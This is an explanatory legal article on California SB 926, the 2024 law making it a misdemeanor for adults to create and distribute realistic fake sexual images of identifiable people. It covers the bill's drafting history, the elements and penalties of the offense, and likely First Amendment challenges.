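# California SB 926 (2024): the crime of creating and distributing realistic fake sexual images

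## The gap in California law and how the bill was drafted

California Senate Bill 926 makes it a misdemeanor for an adult to create and distribute a realistic fake sexual image of a real, identifiable person. State Senator Aisha Wahab, a Democrat from Hayward, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The law covers one use of deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings, made or altered by computer, that falsely appear to be authentic records of real people.

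The bill added one clause to section 647(j)(4) of the Penal Code, which already contained California's "revenge porn" crime. Most of the clause repeats the wording of that older crime. Both crimes require that the distributor knew or should have known that serious emotional distress would result, and that the person depicted suffered it. The enacted text of SB 926 does not require the distributor to intend the distress, though many summaries say it does. An earlier version of the revenge porn law did require that intent.

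### The 2013 offense and why a fake fell outside it

Senator Anthony Cannella's SB 255 of 2013 made California one of the first states, along with New Jersey, to punish revenge porn, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 926* (2024). Typically, a couple had broken up and one of them then published the other's intimate pictures. The original wording, reproduced in a footnote to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2024), applied only to a person who photographed or recorded someone's intimate body parts on the understanding that the image would stay private, and who later distributed it "with the intent to cause serious emotional distress." It did not cover pictures that victims had taken themselves and sent to a partner. Cannella's SB 1255 extended the crime to these pictures in 2014.

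By 2024 the revenge porn statute applied regardless of who took the picture, and "knows or should know" had replaced intent to cause distress. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1856* (2024), written that June, still listed the old intent requirement as a feature of the statute. Two other bills had also changed the law by then. SB 23 of 2021 allowed prosecutors to file within a year of discovering the offense, up to four years after the distribution, and SB 1081 of 2022 defined "distribute" and "identifiable."

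Through all these changes, the crime (now section 647(j)(4)(A)(i), or "the 2013 offense") still applied only when the people involved "agree or understand that the image shall remain private."

Prosecutors in the High Tech Crimes and Appellate divisions of the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office concluded that they could not use the 2013 offense against someone who distributed a fake. The office explained why in a letter to the Legislature, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 926* (2024), a compilation of the bill's official digests and committee analyses. The 2013 offense requires an image of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or of that person engaged in a listed sexual act. In a fake, the body is not that person's and the act never took place. The offense also requires a shared understanding about privacy, which cannot exist when the person depicted does not know about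 the image.

This view came from an office that wanted a wider statute, and its letter cited no court ruling. Still, its point about privacy is hard to rebut. Lawyers could argue over whether a real face on an invented body counts as an image of that person's body, but they could hardly show that a stranger who took a woman's photograph from social media had an understanding with her to keep the image private. A couple who made a fake together and agreed not to share it might meet the privacy condition, but the prosecutor would still have to explain whose body it showed.

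Senate committee staff also wrote that deepfakes may cause the same emotional harm as the conduct covered by the 2013 offense, but that the intent differs. The 2013 offense protects someone who shared a picture in confidence with a recipient who then broke that trust. A deepfake's maker may never have met the victim, and may intend parody or political comment if the victim is a public figure.

Legislators had tried to fill the gap before. A 2019 law gave people depicted in sexual deepfakes the right to sue, but AB 1280, a bill to make such deepfakes a crime, failed in the Assembly Public Safety Committee that year. A bill by Assembly Member Tri Ta stalled in the same committee in 2023.

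### The events lawmakers cited

One of two episodes from early 2024 that recur in the committee papers involved a Beverly Hills middle school. The Los Angeles Times reported on 3 March that students there had allegedly shared pictures made with an AI app that put classmates' faces on generated nude bodies. After an investigation the students faced expulsion, and Superintendent Michael Bregy said that sixteen eighth-graders were victims and five more were "egregiously involved." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 926* (2024) includes Bregy's figures and cites a press report of similar allegations at a third school in Southern California. Committee staff described nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, as cheap and available on a phone.

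In the other episode, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated on the social media platform X in the weeks before the 2024 Super Bowl, and X took several days to remove them. Wahab mentioned Swift when presenting the bill to the Senate Public Safety Committee in April, according to Courthouse News' *California legislative committee approves deepfake bill*.

Celebrities had long been the usual targets. Senate staff cited a 2019 study by the cybersecurity company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes online were sexually explicit and that 99% of those showed women who worked in entertainment. The school cases involved private individuals and were the more urgent reason for a new crime. But SB 926 as enacted exempts anyone under 18, so it would not cover students like the Beverly Hills offenders, who were in eighth grade.

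### From transit plan to deepfake crime

SB 926 started out as a transport bill. The version Wahab introduced on 12 January 2024 would have required the state Transportation Agency to plan a merger of the public transit agencies in the nine-county San Francisco Bay Area. On 20 March, Wahab replaced the entire text with a crime of distributing sexual deepfakes. According to the official history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Crimes* (2024), the new text went back to the transportation committee, and the Senate withdrew it a day later. It reached the Public Safety Committee, which Wahab chaired, on 3 April. The record gives no reason for the switch. The change came seventeen days after the Los Angeles Times report, and the Senate papers name the District Attorney's Office as the source of the deepfake bill, so the report and the office probably both played a part.

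The March text covered any intimate image "created or altered through digitization." It defined digitization as realistically altering an image using either pictures of another person or computer-generated ones. Distributing such an image would have been a crime if the distributor knew or should have known that the person depicted had not consented to the distribution and that it would cause serious emotional distress, and if the person then suffered that distress.

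Staff of the Public Safety Committee thought the March text was too broad. It would have punished distributing a realistic-looking image "even if no one actually would believe the image to be real," for instance because everyone knew that the event in it could not have happened. The staff also worried that someone who forwarded a fake made by another person could be guilty even if they honestly thought it was genuine. They warned that the bill might face a First Amendment challenge for these reasons.

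The committee approved the bill 5-0 on 23 April, subject to amendments. The amended text of 24 April dropped the term "digitization" and required that the image be made in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it was authentic, which is the realism test in the present law. The committee papers do not give Wahab's reason for adding the test, but she was very likely responding to the committee staff, since they had criticized the bill for lacking one and the amendment came the day after the hearing.

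The April amendment also deleted the condition about consent, but the reason is much less clear. The staff had not criticized that condition. Perhaps Wahab wanted the new crime to match the 2013 offense, which has no separate consent element. The District Attorney's letter had already described the proposed crime without one. The deletion attracted little notice, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the April text still listed lack of consent as something a prosecutor would have to prove.

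On 16 May, an amendment changed "distributes" to "creates and distributes." Its main effect was to leave many distributors out, since a person must now create the image as well as distribute it. A note by the Appropriations Committee, under the heading "Author Amendments," gives the purpose as to "clarify that the offense applies to individuals who create a digital image," which, read literally, suggests that the amendment brought creators in. Leaving out people who only distribute would meet the objection about innocent forwarders, but the note does not mention them, so the connection is an inference. Money may also have mattered. The bill had gone onto the committee's suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision. Staff had calculated that counties would pay $145,000 if courts sent just ten people a year to jail for six months each, and a narrower crime would cost less.

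Legislative staff described the result inconsistently. The summary of a 7 August Assembly analysis refers to a crime to "create and distribute" such images, but a few paragraphs later the wording is "create or distribute".

### AB 1856 and the exemption for minors

Ta returned to the subject two months before Wahab took it up. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1856* (2024) lists Ta and Assembly Member Evan Low as its authors and 18 January as the date of introduction. AB 1856 proposed a misdemeanor in the same part of the Penal Code, with the same distress requirement. It was wider than SB 926 in some respects, since it covered sound recordings and its definition of distribution named email and text messages. It kept the condition that the distributor knew or should have known about the lack of consent. For most of its time in the Legislature, the bill applied to people who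 forwarded the material as well as those who created it.

Unlike SB 926, this bill met organized opposition. The California Public Defenders Association and ACLU California Action, the lobbying arm of the state's civil liberties groups, both argued that it violated the First Amendment. The ACLU also feared that it would lead to "further criminalization of youth, particularly youth of color." It cited a study in which 73% of teenagers aged 17 or younger had been exposed to online pornography, and noted that young people often share such material. A teenager who passed a deepfake to a friend could end up in jail. The ACLU accepted that the conduct might be harmful but considered jail too harsh and likely to backfire.

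The California District Attorneys Association drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It wrote that deepfakes were spreading in high schools and middle schools, often because someone wanted to shame or intimidate a classmate, and that the trauma could last. Both sides accepted that many of the offenders were children, but they disagreed about whether criminal courts should handle them.

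From 16 May, Ta's bill applied only to adults, a limit that Senate staff thought was "likely meant to address" the worry about young people. When the Senate Public Safety Committee heard the bill on 25 June, the ACLU was no longer listed as an opponent, but the public defenders were. The staff repeated their warning about people who forward a fake they believe is real. The next day, an amendment limited the bill, like SB 926, to people who both create and distribute the images, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2024) show. This sequence makes it more likely that the same objection prompted the May change to SB 926, which had come before the same committee with the same flaw.

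SB 926 still applied to minors at that stage. The Assembly analysis of 7 August noted this difference from AB 1856, and on 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11-0 to pass SB 926 with amendments. The text of 19 August exempts anyone who was under 18 at the time of the offense. No committee paper gives the reason. The obvious possible explanation is the ACLU's objection to AB 1856, although the ACLU never registered opposition to SB 926 during the five months when the bill covered minors.

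Also on 15 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee held AB 1856 under submission, and the bill went no further. The record contains no reason for that decision either. By then the two bills were so alike that AB 1856 would have added little to SB 926 beyond sound recordings and a consent condition.

### Sponsors, supporters and votes

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organization that proposes it to a legislator. The Senate analyses of SB 926 name the Los Angeles County District Attorney as the sponsor, but the Assembly documents are inconsistent. In July, the Assembly privacy committee's synopsis named the Crime Victims Alliance as sponsor and the District Attorney as a supporter, while the list at the end of the same document gave the District Attorney as sponsor. The Assembly's August analysis named both as sponsors.

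The final list of supporters has 28 entries, most of them police and sheriffs' associations. It also includes the District Attorney, the cities of San Jose, Santa Clara and Chino Hills, and the technology industry group TechNet. Nobody registered opposition at any point, so the most searching criticism came from the committees' own staff. Legislators from both parties signed on to the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB926* (2024) lists Senator Josh Becker, two other Democrats, and the Republicans Diane Dixon and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh alongside Wahab.

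The Senate passed the bill 38-0 on 24 May, with 30 Democrats and 8 Republicans in favor and two Democrats absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). Three other bills that year also rewrote section 647, so a final technical amendment on 22 August added language to keep one new version of the section from erasing the changes in another. The Assembly passed the bill 75-0 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 40-0 two days later.

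## What the prosecution must prove

### The current text of section 647

The SB 926 clause was unchanged as of March 2025, according to WomensLaw's *647. Disorderly conduct*, a copy of the section on a legal information site for survivors of abuse. Three other 2024 bills that amended section 647 could have altered it: AB 1962, AB 1874 and SB 1414. Governor Newsom signed AB 1962 on 22 September, three days after SB 926, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 1962* (2024). The California Legislature's *SB 1414* contained language for merging all four sets of changes.

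AB 1962 broadened the 2013 offense, which used to require a shared understanding that the image would stay private. Prosecutors can now instead prove that the distributor knowingly recorded or obtained the image without authorization, if the recording took place where the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. They can also prove that the distributor knowingly obtained the image by exceeding his authorized access to that person's accounts, messages or files. Someone who makes a fake from a photograph on a public profile does none of these things, so prosecutors still need SB 926 for such fakes.

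The Legislature amended section 647 again through AB 379, a bill mainly about prostitution and human trafficking that became law on 30 July 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB379* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 379* (2025) reprints the full section with the SB 926 clause unchanged. Legislators amend this section often, so a lawyer handling a case would have to check for later changes.

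### Creating and distributing

The crime applies to a person who "intentionally creates and distributes or causes to be distributed" a covered image. Distribution "includes exhibiting in public or giving possession," so sending a picture to one friend is enough. Posting it on Facebook also counts, as an appellate court held for the older crime in *People v. Iniguez* (2016). A person causes distribution by arranging it, specifically requesting it, or intentionally getting someone else to do it.

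The section does not define "creates." Someone who uploads a photograph to a nudify app has surely created the resulting image in the ordinary sense, even though the software drew it. The law is less clear when a man pays an artist to make a fake and then posts it himself, because the clause has no rule for cases where one person creates the image and another distributes it. A prosecutor would probably argue that the customer created the image through the artist.

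A larger problem is that the phrase "creates and distributes or causes to be distributed" can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, the defendant must have made the image and then either distributed it or caused its distribution. On a wide reading, "causes to be distributed" is a separate way to commit the crime, so a person who made nothing would be guilty if he got someone else to distribute the fake.

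The grammar allows the wide reading, and the distress requirement slightly supports it, because it concerns what "the person distributing the image" knew. A version of the rival bill AB 1856 reproduced by CalMatters has "the person creating and distributing the deepfake" in the same place, so drafters in that session could have tied the knowledge requirement to the creator. But the phrase in SB 926 comes from the 2013 offense, as does most of the bill's other wording, so the difference may just be a result of copying.

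The narrow reading is better supported. The April text already contained the phrase "distributes or causes to be distributed," and the May amendment added "creates and" before it. In July, staff of the Assembly privacy committee described the bill as adding "the creation and distribution of fake images" to the law. Senate Public Safety Committee staff noted that the state's 2019 civil law on sexual deepfakes has a separate provision for people who disclose material they did not create. SB 926 has no such provision.

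The wide reading also has odd results. A man who forwarded a fake he had not created would be innocent, but he would be guilty if he asked a friend to forward it. He could be guilty even if he thought the image was genuine, since the clause does not require the defendant to know that it is fake. The committee staff had complained in April about this problem with innocent forwarders. The narrow reading avoids it because a creator always knows that the image is fake.

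No court appears to have chosen between the readings, but the evidence for this is weak. Shouse Law, a criminal defense firm, quotes the whole clause in its guide to section 647(j)(4), but the decisions it cites on the criminal statute are from 2015 and 2016, before SB 926. A law firm's guide may also miss cases that a search of the case law would find, and trial courts resolve many misdemeanors without a published opinion.

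### The image and the person it shows

The clause lists photorealistic, digital, electronic, computer and computer-generated images, and any "other pictorial representation." The image does not have to be made with AI. A composite made by hand in a photo editor qualifies, and a sufficiently lifelike painting might. The clause does not mention video, but a video is a series of images, and Shouse Law describes the statute as covering both images and video. A fake sound recording is not pictorial, so the crime does not cover it.

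The word "representation" also helps address the Los Angeles prosecutors' point that the body in a fake is not the victim's, because a picture can represent a woman's body without recording it.

The image must show either an intimate body part or a sexual act. Intimate body parts are the genitals, the anus and, for a female, any part of the breast below the top of the areola, and the part must be uncovered or clearly visible through clothing. The definition does not include buttocks. The listed acts are sexual intercourse, sodomy, oral copulation, sexual penetration and masturbation. A fake of a woman in opaque underwear or a man with a bare chest is therefore outside the clause unless the person appears to be engaged in one of those acts.

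The person depicted must be real, "identifiable," and someone other than the defendant. "Identifiable" means that someone, including the victim, could recognize the victim, a definition that section 647 also uses for secret filming. Nobody has to establish who the victim is. An invented face that resembles nobody would not qualify, but a distinctive tattoo could make the victim identifiable even if the fake hides the face. The definition does not settle whether a name in a caption is enough when nothing in the picture is recognizable. Shouse Law's description of the standard, that it must be "probable" that someone could identify the person, is stricter than the statute.

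### The realism test

The prosecutor must prove that the defendant made the image "in a manner that would cause a reasonable person to believe" it to be an authentic image of the person depicted. This standard is objective, so the prosecutor does not need a witness who believed the image was real. A crude collage does not meet the standard just because one gullible viewer believed it.

The wording ties the test to how the image was made but leaves open how much the reasonable person knows. That person might see only the picture, or might also see the caption and the website's name and know that the woman pictured was in another country that day. The committee staff who had criticized the March text were worried about images that looked realistic but that the average person would know to be fake, which favors considering the context. But the enacted words "created in a manner" fit better with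 looking at the picture alone. AB 1856 was somewhat clearer, since it covered media that would falsely appear authentic to "a reasonable observer."

A missing comma causes a smaller difficulty. The realism test comes at the end of the description of covered images, directly after the sexual acts, so a prosecutor could argue that it applies only to images of those acts and that a fake nude need not be realistic. The Assembly privacy committee's summary of the bill has a comma before the test, which makes it apply to nudes as well. A court would very probably read the clause the same way, because the staff's objection in April covered any fake that nobody would believe.

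### Distress and the missing consent element

The prosecution must prove that the distributor knew, or should have known, that distributing the image "will cause serious emotional distress," and that the person depicted then suffered "that distress." The word "will" makes the first part harder to prove than if the law required only a risk of distress. The phrase "that distress" means the distress must come from the distribution, so a woman's distress at learning that a man made a fake of her and kept it on his laptop would not count.

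Section 647 does not define serious emotional distress. A prosecutor would normally rely on the victim's account and on evidence such as missed work or medical treatment.

Under the enacted text, someone who posts a picture as a prank is still guilty if he should have known that it would cause distress. An honest belief that the victim would laugh rules out only actual knowledge. Shouse Law oversimplifies this when it lists a lack of intent to cause distress as a defense and gives the example of a prankster who thought the other person would find the picture funny.

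The clause also does not require the prosecutor to prove separately that the person depicted did not consent, or that the distributor knew this. Consent can still defeat a case indirectly. If a woman has agreed to the posting of a fake nude of herself, the person who posts it will usually have no reason to expect serious distress, and she may suffer none.

A person can consent to the release of a fake image and still be distressed by it. Suppose an actress agrees to the release of a fake nude scene, then tells the producer that the prospect has made her ill, and he releases it anyway. Because he knew the release would distress her, every written element of the crime might be present despite her permission. Shouse Law treats consent as a complete defense to charges under section 647(j)(4), and a court might well agree, but it would have to find that defense outside the SB 926 clause.

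### The offender's age

A person who was under 18 "at the time the person committed the offense" is exempt. The exemption covers only the SB 926 clause, so a minor can still be charged under the 2013 offense or another law. The victim may be any age.

Someone who makes a fake at 17 and posts it at 18 is probably not exempt, because there is no offense until they distribute it. The statute is unclear on whether the prosecutor must prove the defendant's age or the defendant must raise it, but a birth certificate will usually settle how old the defendant was.

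### The four exceptions

The exceptions apply to both crimes in section 647(j)(4). A person may distribute an image while reporting unlawful activity, when a subpoena or another court order requires it for a legal case, or as part of a lawful public proceeding. A person may also distribute an image if the distribution is "related to a matter of public concern or public interest," but the depicted person's fame alone does not satisfy this exception.

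The public concern exception is probably the only one that will matter much under SB 926, but Shouse Law's list of exceptions omits it. On the narrow reading, a victim who takes a fake to the police and a lawyer who produces one under a subpoena commit no crime, because they did not make it. Someone who did make the fake will seldom have distributed it to report a crime, but may well claim to have been commenting on public affairs. The section does not define public concern.

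### Penalties

Section 647 makes the SB 926 offense a misdemeanor but sets no specific penalty for a first offense against an adult, so the general rule in Penal Code section 19 applies, with a maximum of six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both. CriminalDefenseLawyer's *Revenge Porn Laws in California*, last updated in 2022, gives those figures for the 2013 offense, and a Shouse Law page that quotes the SB 926 clause gives the same figures.

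The maximum rises to one year in county jail, a $2,000 fine, or both if the victim was a minor or the defendant has violated subdivision (j) before. Subdivision (j) also covers peeping into bedrooms and secret filming, so a defendant with a record for either could face the higher maximum for a first deepfake. The text does not require the defendant to have known a minor victim's age. CriminalDefenseLawyer gives the jail limit as 364 days because another section of the Penal Code reduces every one-year misdemeanor maximum by a day.

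A repeat SB 926 offense remains a misdemeanor. Shouse Law's warning that a second offense against a minor can be a felony applies only to secret filming under paragraph (3) of subdivision (j). The section does allow a heavier punishment if the same conduct breaks another law. A defendant who also broke into a computer to get the source photograph could face a separate charge under section 502, but section 654 may bar the court from punishing him twice.

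### A worked example

Suppose a 30-year-old man takes a coworker's portrait from their company's website, runs it through a nudify app and posts the result to a group chat of colleagues. She hears about it that afternoon and is too upset to come to work for a week.

He created the image with the app, and he distributed it by giving everyone in the chat a copy. It shows her bare breasts, and her colleagues recognize her face. It looks like an ordinary photograph, so it passes the realism test. Any adult should know that a fake nude circulating among a woman's colleagues will cause her serious distress, and her week away from work is good evidence that it did. He is over 18 and no exception applies. He is guilty, and for a first offense he faces up to six months in jail.

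The table changes one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | Result | Does the text settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| He never shares the picture | No crime, because the clause requires distribution | Yes |
| A friend in the chat forwards it | The maker is still guilty of his own posting; the friend is not guilty, having created nothing | Yes, unless the friend gets someone else to send it |
| It carries a visible "AI-generated" label | Probably no crime if the label is prominent and part of the picture | No |
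| The label is only in the file's metadata | Probably still a crime | No, though the prosecutor has the better argument |
| The coworker never learns of it | No crime in the ordinary case, because she suffers no distress | Yes |
| The maker is 17 | No crime under this clause | Yes |
| The subject is a politician and the picture is satire | Depends on how realistic it is and what it is about | No |

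The friend's liability is uncertain only if he asks someone else to pass the picture on, which is a crime under the wide reading but not the narrow one.

A label matters because of the realism test. If the maker stamps "AI-generated" across the middle of the picture, a reasonable person who reads it will not think the picture is authentic, so the maker has a strong defense. The defense weakens as the label shrinks, because a reasonable person might not notice tiny gray letters in a corner. A caption in the chat is a weaker defense still, because the maker typed it when he posted the picture, and the test concerns how he created the picture. He could reply that nobody in the chat was deceived, which is the situation the committee staff had worried about. A prosecutor could argue that even a large stamp does not matter if the body underneath looks real. The coworker may be just as humiliated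 with the label as without it, and makers could easily avoid liability if a court accepted labels as a complete defense. If someone then cropped the label off and reposted the picture, the court would have to decide whether cropping counts as creating a new image.

People viewing a picture in a group chat do not see its metadata, the hidden information stored in the file. One of the methods in California's labeling law, SB 942, is to place a label only in the metadata, which would leave the picture looking as authentic as before. The maker's best argument is that some apps read the metadata and display a notice, but he would need to show that a reasonable viewer would have seen one.

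If the coworker finds the picture a year later and is distressed, the last element is met and the crime is complete. The case is more awkward if she never sees or hears of the picture but becomes seriously distressed because colleagues have begun to avoid her. The distribution caused that distress, and the clause does not expressly require her to know the cause.

Satire of a politician may fall outside the crime in two ways. An obvious caricature is not covered, whatever its message, because it fails the realism test. The maker of a lifelike fake has to rely on the public concern exception, and the politician's fame alone is not enough to qualify. If a realistic nude of a governor mocks the governor's vote on a public nudity law, the maker can argue that its distribution is "related to" a public matter. The statute does not require the connection to be close or the nudity to be necessary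 to the joke. The state's civil law on sexual deepfakes expressly protects commentary and works of political value. The criminal clause has no such wording, so a court would have to decide how much of that protection the public concern exception provides.

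## Free speech challenges and practical obstacles to prosecution

The fullest constitutional case against a crime of this kind comes from the opponents of AB 1856 and from legislative staff. The First Amendment generally forbids the government to restrict speech because of its content, apart from a few exceptions such as obscenity and defamation. On this argument, a ban on sexual deepfakes restricts content and fits none of the exceptions, so courts must apply strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The ban would fail that test, the argument concludes, because it covers more than it needs to.

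SB 926 almost certainly restricts speech based on its content, because it criminalizes a realistic fake of a woman undressed but not an equally realistic fake of her robbing a bank. The rest of the free speech challenge is more open to dispute.

### Obscenity, defamation and actual malice

Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious value. Oswalt (2025) argues that most deepfake pornography would meet this test. That is plausible for fakes of sexual acts, and a prosecutor could use this argument to defend an individual conviction. But SB 926 does not require proof of any part of the *Miller* test. It also covers nude images that show no sexual act, and the Supreme Court has held that nudity alone does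 not make a picture obscene.

Pascale (2023) proposed a new exception for deepfake pornography, modeled on the law of "morphed" child pornography, in which someone alters an innocent picture of a real child to look sexual. In *Brasse v. State* (2025), the Appellate Court of Maryland explained that such pictures have no protection because, if they use a real child's face and look authentic, they cause that child reputational and emotional harm. Adults suffer those harms too, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to create new exceptions since *United States v. Stevens* (2010), and a California trial judge is unlikely to be the first to create one for deepfake pornography.

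Defamation is a closer fit, because a realistic fake can amount to a false statement about the person it shows. ACLU California Action based its case against AB 1856 on the limits of that exception, in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. False speech about a public figure loses protection only if the speaker acted with actual malice, meaning he knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The ACLU gave the example of a deepfake of a family-values politician having sex with a sex worker. Someone who shared it believing it was real could have been guilty under AB 1856.

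The ACLU added that, under *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the politician's distress would not solve the problem. In that case the Supreme Court protected a magazine's parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. It held that public figures cannot recover for emotional distress caused by a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. California Senate Public Safety Committee staff raised the same issue about SB 926 in April 2024, when the bill still covered people who only forwarded an image.

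The May amendment removed most of this difficulty by requiring the distributor to have created the image, since a person who makes a fake normally knows it is fake. The realism test also helps by excluding the kind of obvious parody that the Court protected in *Hustler*. The objection remains strong only if a court reads "causes to be distributed" broadly enough to again cover defendants who did not create the image. The objection also matters less when the victim is a coworker or classmate, because the actual malice rule protects speech about public officials and public figures.

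A person can share a picture he knows is fake without lying about it. If a man posts a lifelike nude of a senator with the caption "I made this with AI," he makes no false claim, so defamation law offers little support for punishing him. He may still be guilty under SB 926 if the court applies the realism test to the picture alone.

### The level of scrutiny and the state's interest

If no exception applies, a court will probably use strict scrutiny, although laws about sexual content do not always face that test. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their users' ages, according to Howe's *Court allows Texas’ law on age-verification for pornography sites*. That ruling gives California limited help, because the Texas law let adults view the material once they had proved their age, while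 SB 926 bans distribution outright.

The California Public Defenders Association opposed AB 1856 in a letter that the California Senate Committee on Public Safety printed in June 2024. Drawing on an Assembly analysis of the failed 2019 bill, the association doubted that the state had a compelling interest in banning altered images of adults, since courts that upheld bans on altered images of minors had relied on the state's interest in protecting children. It also argued that the 2019 civil law on sexual deepfakes was a far better solution, because a civil defendant does not spend months in jail while the courts settle the constitutional question.

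Rulings on real images weaken the claim about adults. The high courts of Vermont (*State v. VanBuren*, 2019), Minnesota (*State v. Casillas*, 2020) and Indiana (*State v. Katz*, 2022) applied strict scrutiny to bans on sharing intimate images without consent, found the state's interest compelling and upheld the laws. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's ban under intermediate scrutiny in *People v. Austin* (2019). In 2025, South Carolina became the fiftieth state to pass such a ban, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026).

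Those courts were mainly protecting privacy, but a fake reveals nothing true about the victim's body. Assembly privacy committee staff argued in their analysis of AB 1856 that a lifelike depiction "still constitutes a major invasion of privacy." Feldman (2026), in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault*, instead relies on a long-standing common-law right and would make it illegal to turn anyone's photograph into a fake image of that person. Either theory would probably persuade a court that the state's interest is compelling. Even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concedes that Minnesota has a compelling interest in blocking AI-generated sexual imagery, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The harder question is whether SB 926 is narrow enough.

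### *People v. Iniguez*

The main California precedent is the case of Noe Iniguez, who dated Jennifer Fajardo on and off for four years until 2011. She later obtained a restraining order against him. In March 2014, a topless photograph of her appeared on her employer's Facebook page with a message calling her a slut. Iniguez had taken the picture at a beach while they were together, and both had understood that it would stay between them. He became the first person convicted under California's revenge porn law and received a year in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Revenge porn’ conviction is a first under California law* (2014). The jury also convicted him of violating the restraining order.

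On appeal he argued that the law was vague and that it was overbroad, meaning it also punished a substantial amount of protected speech. A defendant can raise overbreadth even if the Constitution does not protect his own speech. Writing for the court in 2016, Acting Presiding Judge Ricciardulli assumed without deciding that people have a free speech right to distribute such photographs, but upheld the law because two conditions kept it narrow. The distributor had to intend to cause serious emotional distress, which excluded accidents and mistakes of fact, and both people had to have understood that the image would remain private.

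SB 926 contains neither condition. In July 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed an assessment that the bill "simply tracks" the existing revenge porn statute, without the requirement that the victim know about the image. But the Legislature had dropped the intent requirement from that statute after the conduct in *Iniguez*, so the court never reviewed the version that SB 926 copied. Even in finding a compelling need, the court referred to people "intentionally causing others serious emotional distress."

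The decision also carries limited authority because it came from the appellate division of a superior court, which hears misdemeanor appeals and does not bind the state's higher courts. The staff analysis of AB 1856 mistakenly attributed it to the California Supreme Court, which had not ruled on a revenge porn law by July 2024.

*Iniguez* is more useful to prosecutors on vagueness. Ricciardulli held that "distributes" and "serious emotional distress" are common words that jurors can understand without a definition. SB 926 uses the same words, so a vagueness challenge to them will probably fail.

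### Whether "should have known" is enough

The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office told legislators that the distress requirement would protect SB 926 from constitutional problems. The requirement does help in part, because distributing a fake that upsets nobody is not a crime. But its "should have known" standard is vulnerable because it punishes carelessness, and the Supreme Court has become wary of jailing people for careless speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making threats merely because a reasonable person would have found his words threatening. The state must show at least that he consciously disregarded the risk that they would be taken as threats.

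*Counterman* was about threats, and a court might limit it to threats. California could also cite the Illinois and Minnesota laws on real images, which those states' high courts upheld. Both laws allowed a conviction if the defendant "should have known" the victim had not consented, and neither required an intent to harm. But both rulings came before *Counterman*, so they offer California weaker support.

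The difference would not matter for most defendants. A man who sends a fake nude of a coworker to her colleagues knows it will distress her, and a jury could convict him under a stricter standard. A prankster who expected his victim to laugh would have the best constitutional argument. If a court reversed his conviction, it might require prosecutors to meet the stricter standard in future cases and leave the rest of the clause in place.

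Legislators could have avoided the constitutional problem by requiring intent to harm or harass, as many other states do. *Is Deepfake Pornography Illegal?*, a legal guide, notes that such intent can be difficult to prove. A maker can say that he posted the picture for money, for attention or as a joke. California's legislators accepted some constitutional risk in exchange for a crime that is easier to prove.

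The other limits in the clause make it unlikely that a court would strike down the whole offense. A defendant arguing overbreadth would have to show that the clause still covers a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the many cases it can properly punish, such as fake nudes of classmates and former girlfriends. A political satirist would do better to argue that the clause is unconstitutional as applied to his own picture. He might be acquitted under the public concern exception before a court had to rule on that argument.

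### Recent rulings on deepfake laws

Federal courts have ruled against election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. In the U.S. District Court case *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), parodists and humorists challenged a California law on "materially deceptive" election content. The judge applied strict scrutiny because the law regulated speech by content, and struck it down, according to AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. In January 2026, a federal judge held a similar Hawaii law unconstitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The Hawaii law covered people who recklessly risked harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.

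These rulings support the view that a deepfake does not lose protection just because it is deceptive. They are a poor guide to whether SB 926 would survive strict scrutiny, because political speech has the strongest protection and a fake nude of a private person usually has nothing to do with politics.

The most prominent fight over a sexual deepfake law is in Minnesota, where a 2026 statute bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic nudes of identifiable people. xAI sued days before the law took effect on 1 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company objected that the law has no safe harbor for firms that try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it covers pictures the person depicted agreed to or even made. It also said the definition of "intimate part" included body parts that people routinely show in public.

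On 4 September a district judge refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law because xAI had failed to show immediate, irreparable harm, and he did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it reveals little about the merits.

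xAI's objections would mostly miss SB 926 in any case. The California clause punishes whoever made and distributed a particular image, excludes pictures of oneself, and defines intimate body parts narrowly. The complaint about consent carries over in part, because the clause has no separate consent element.

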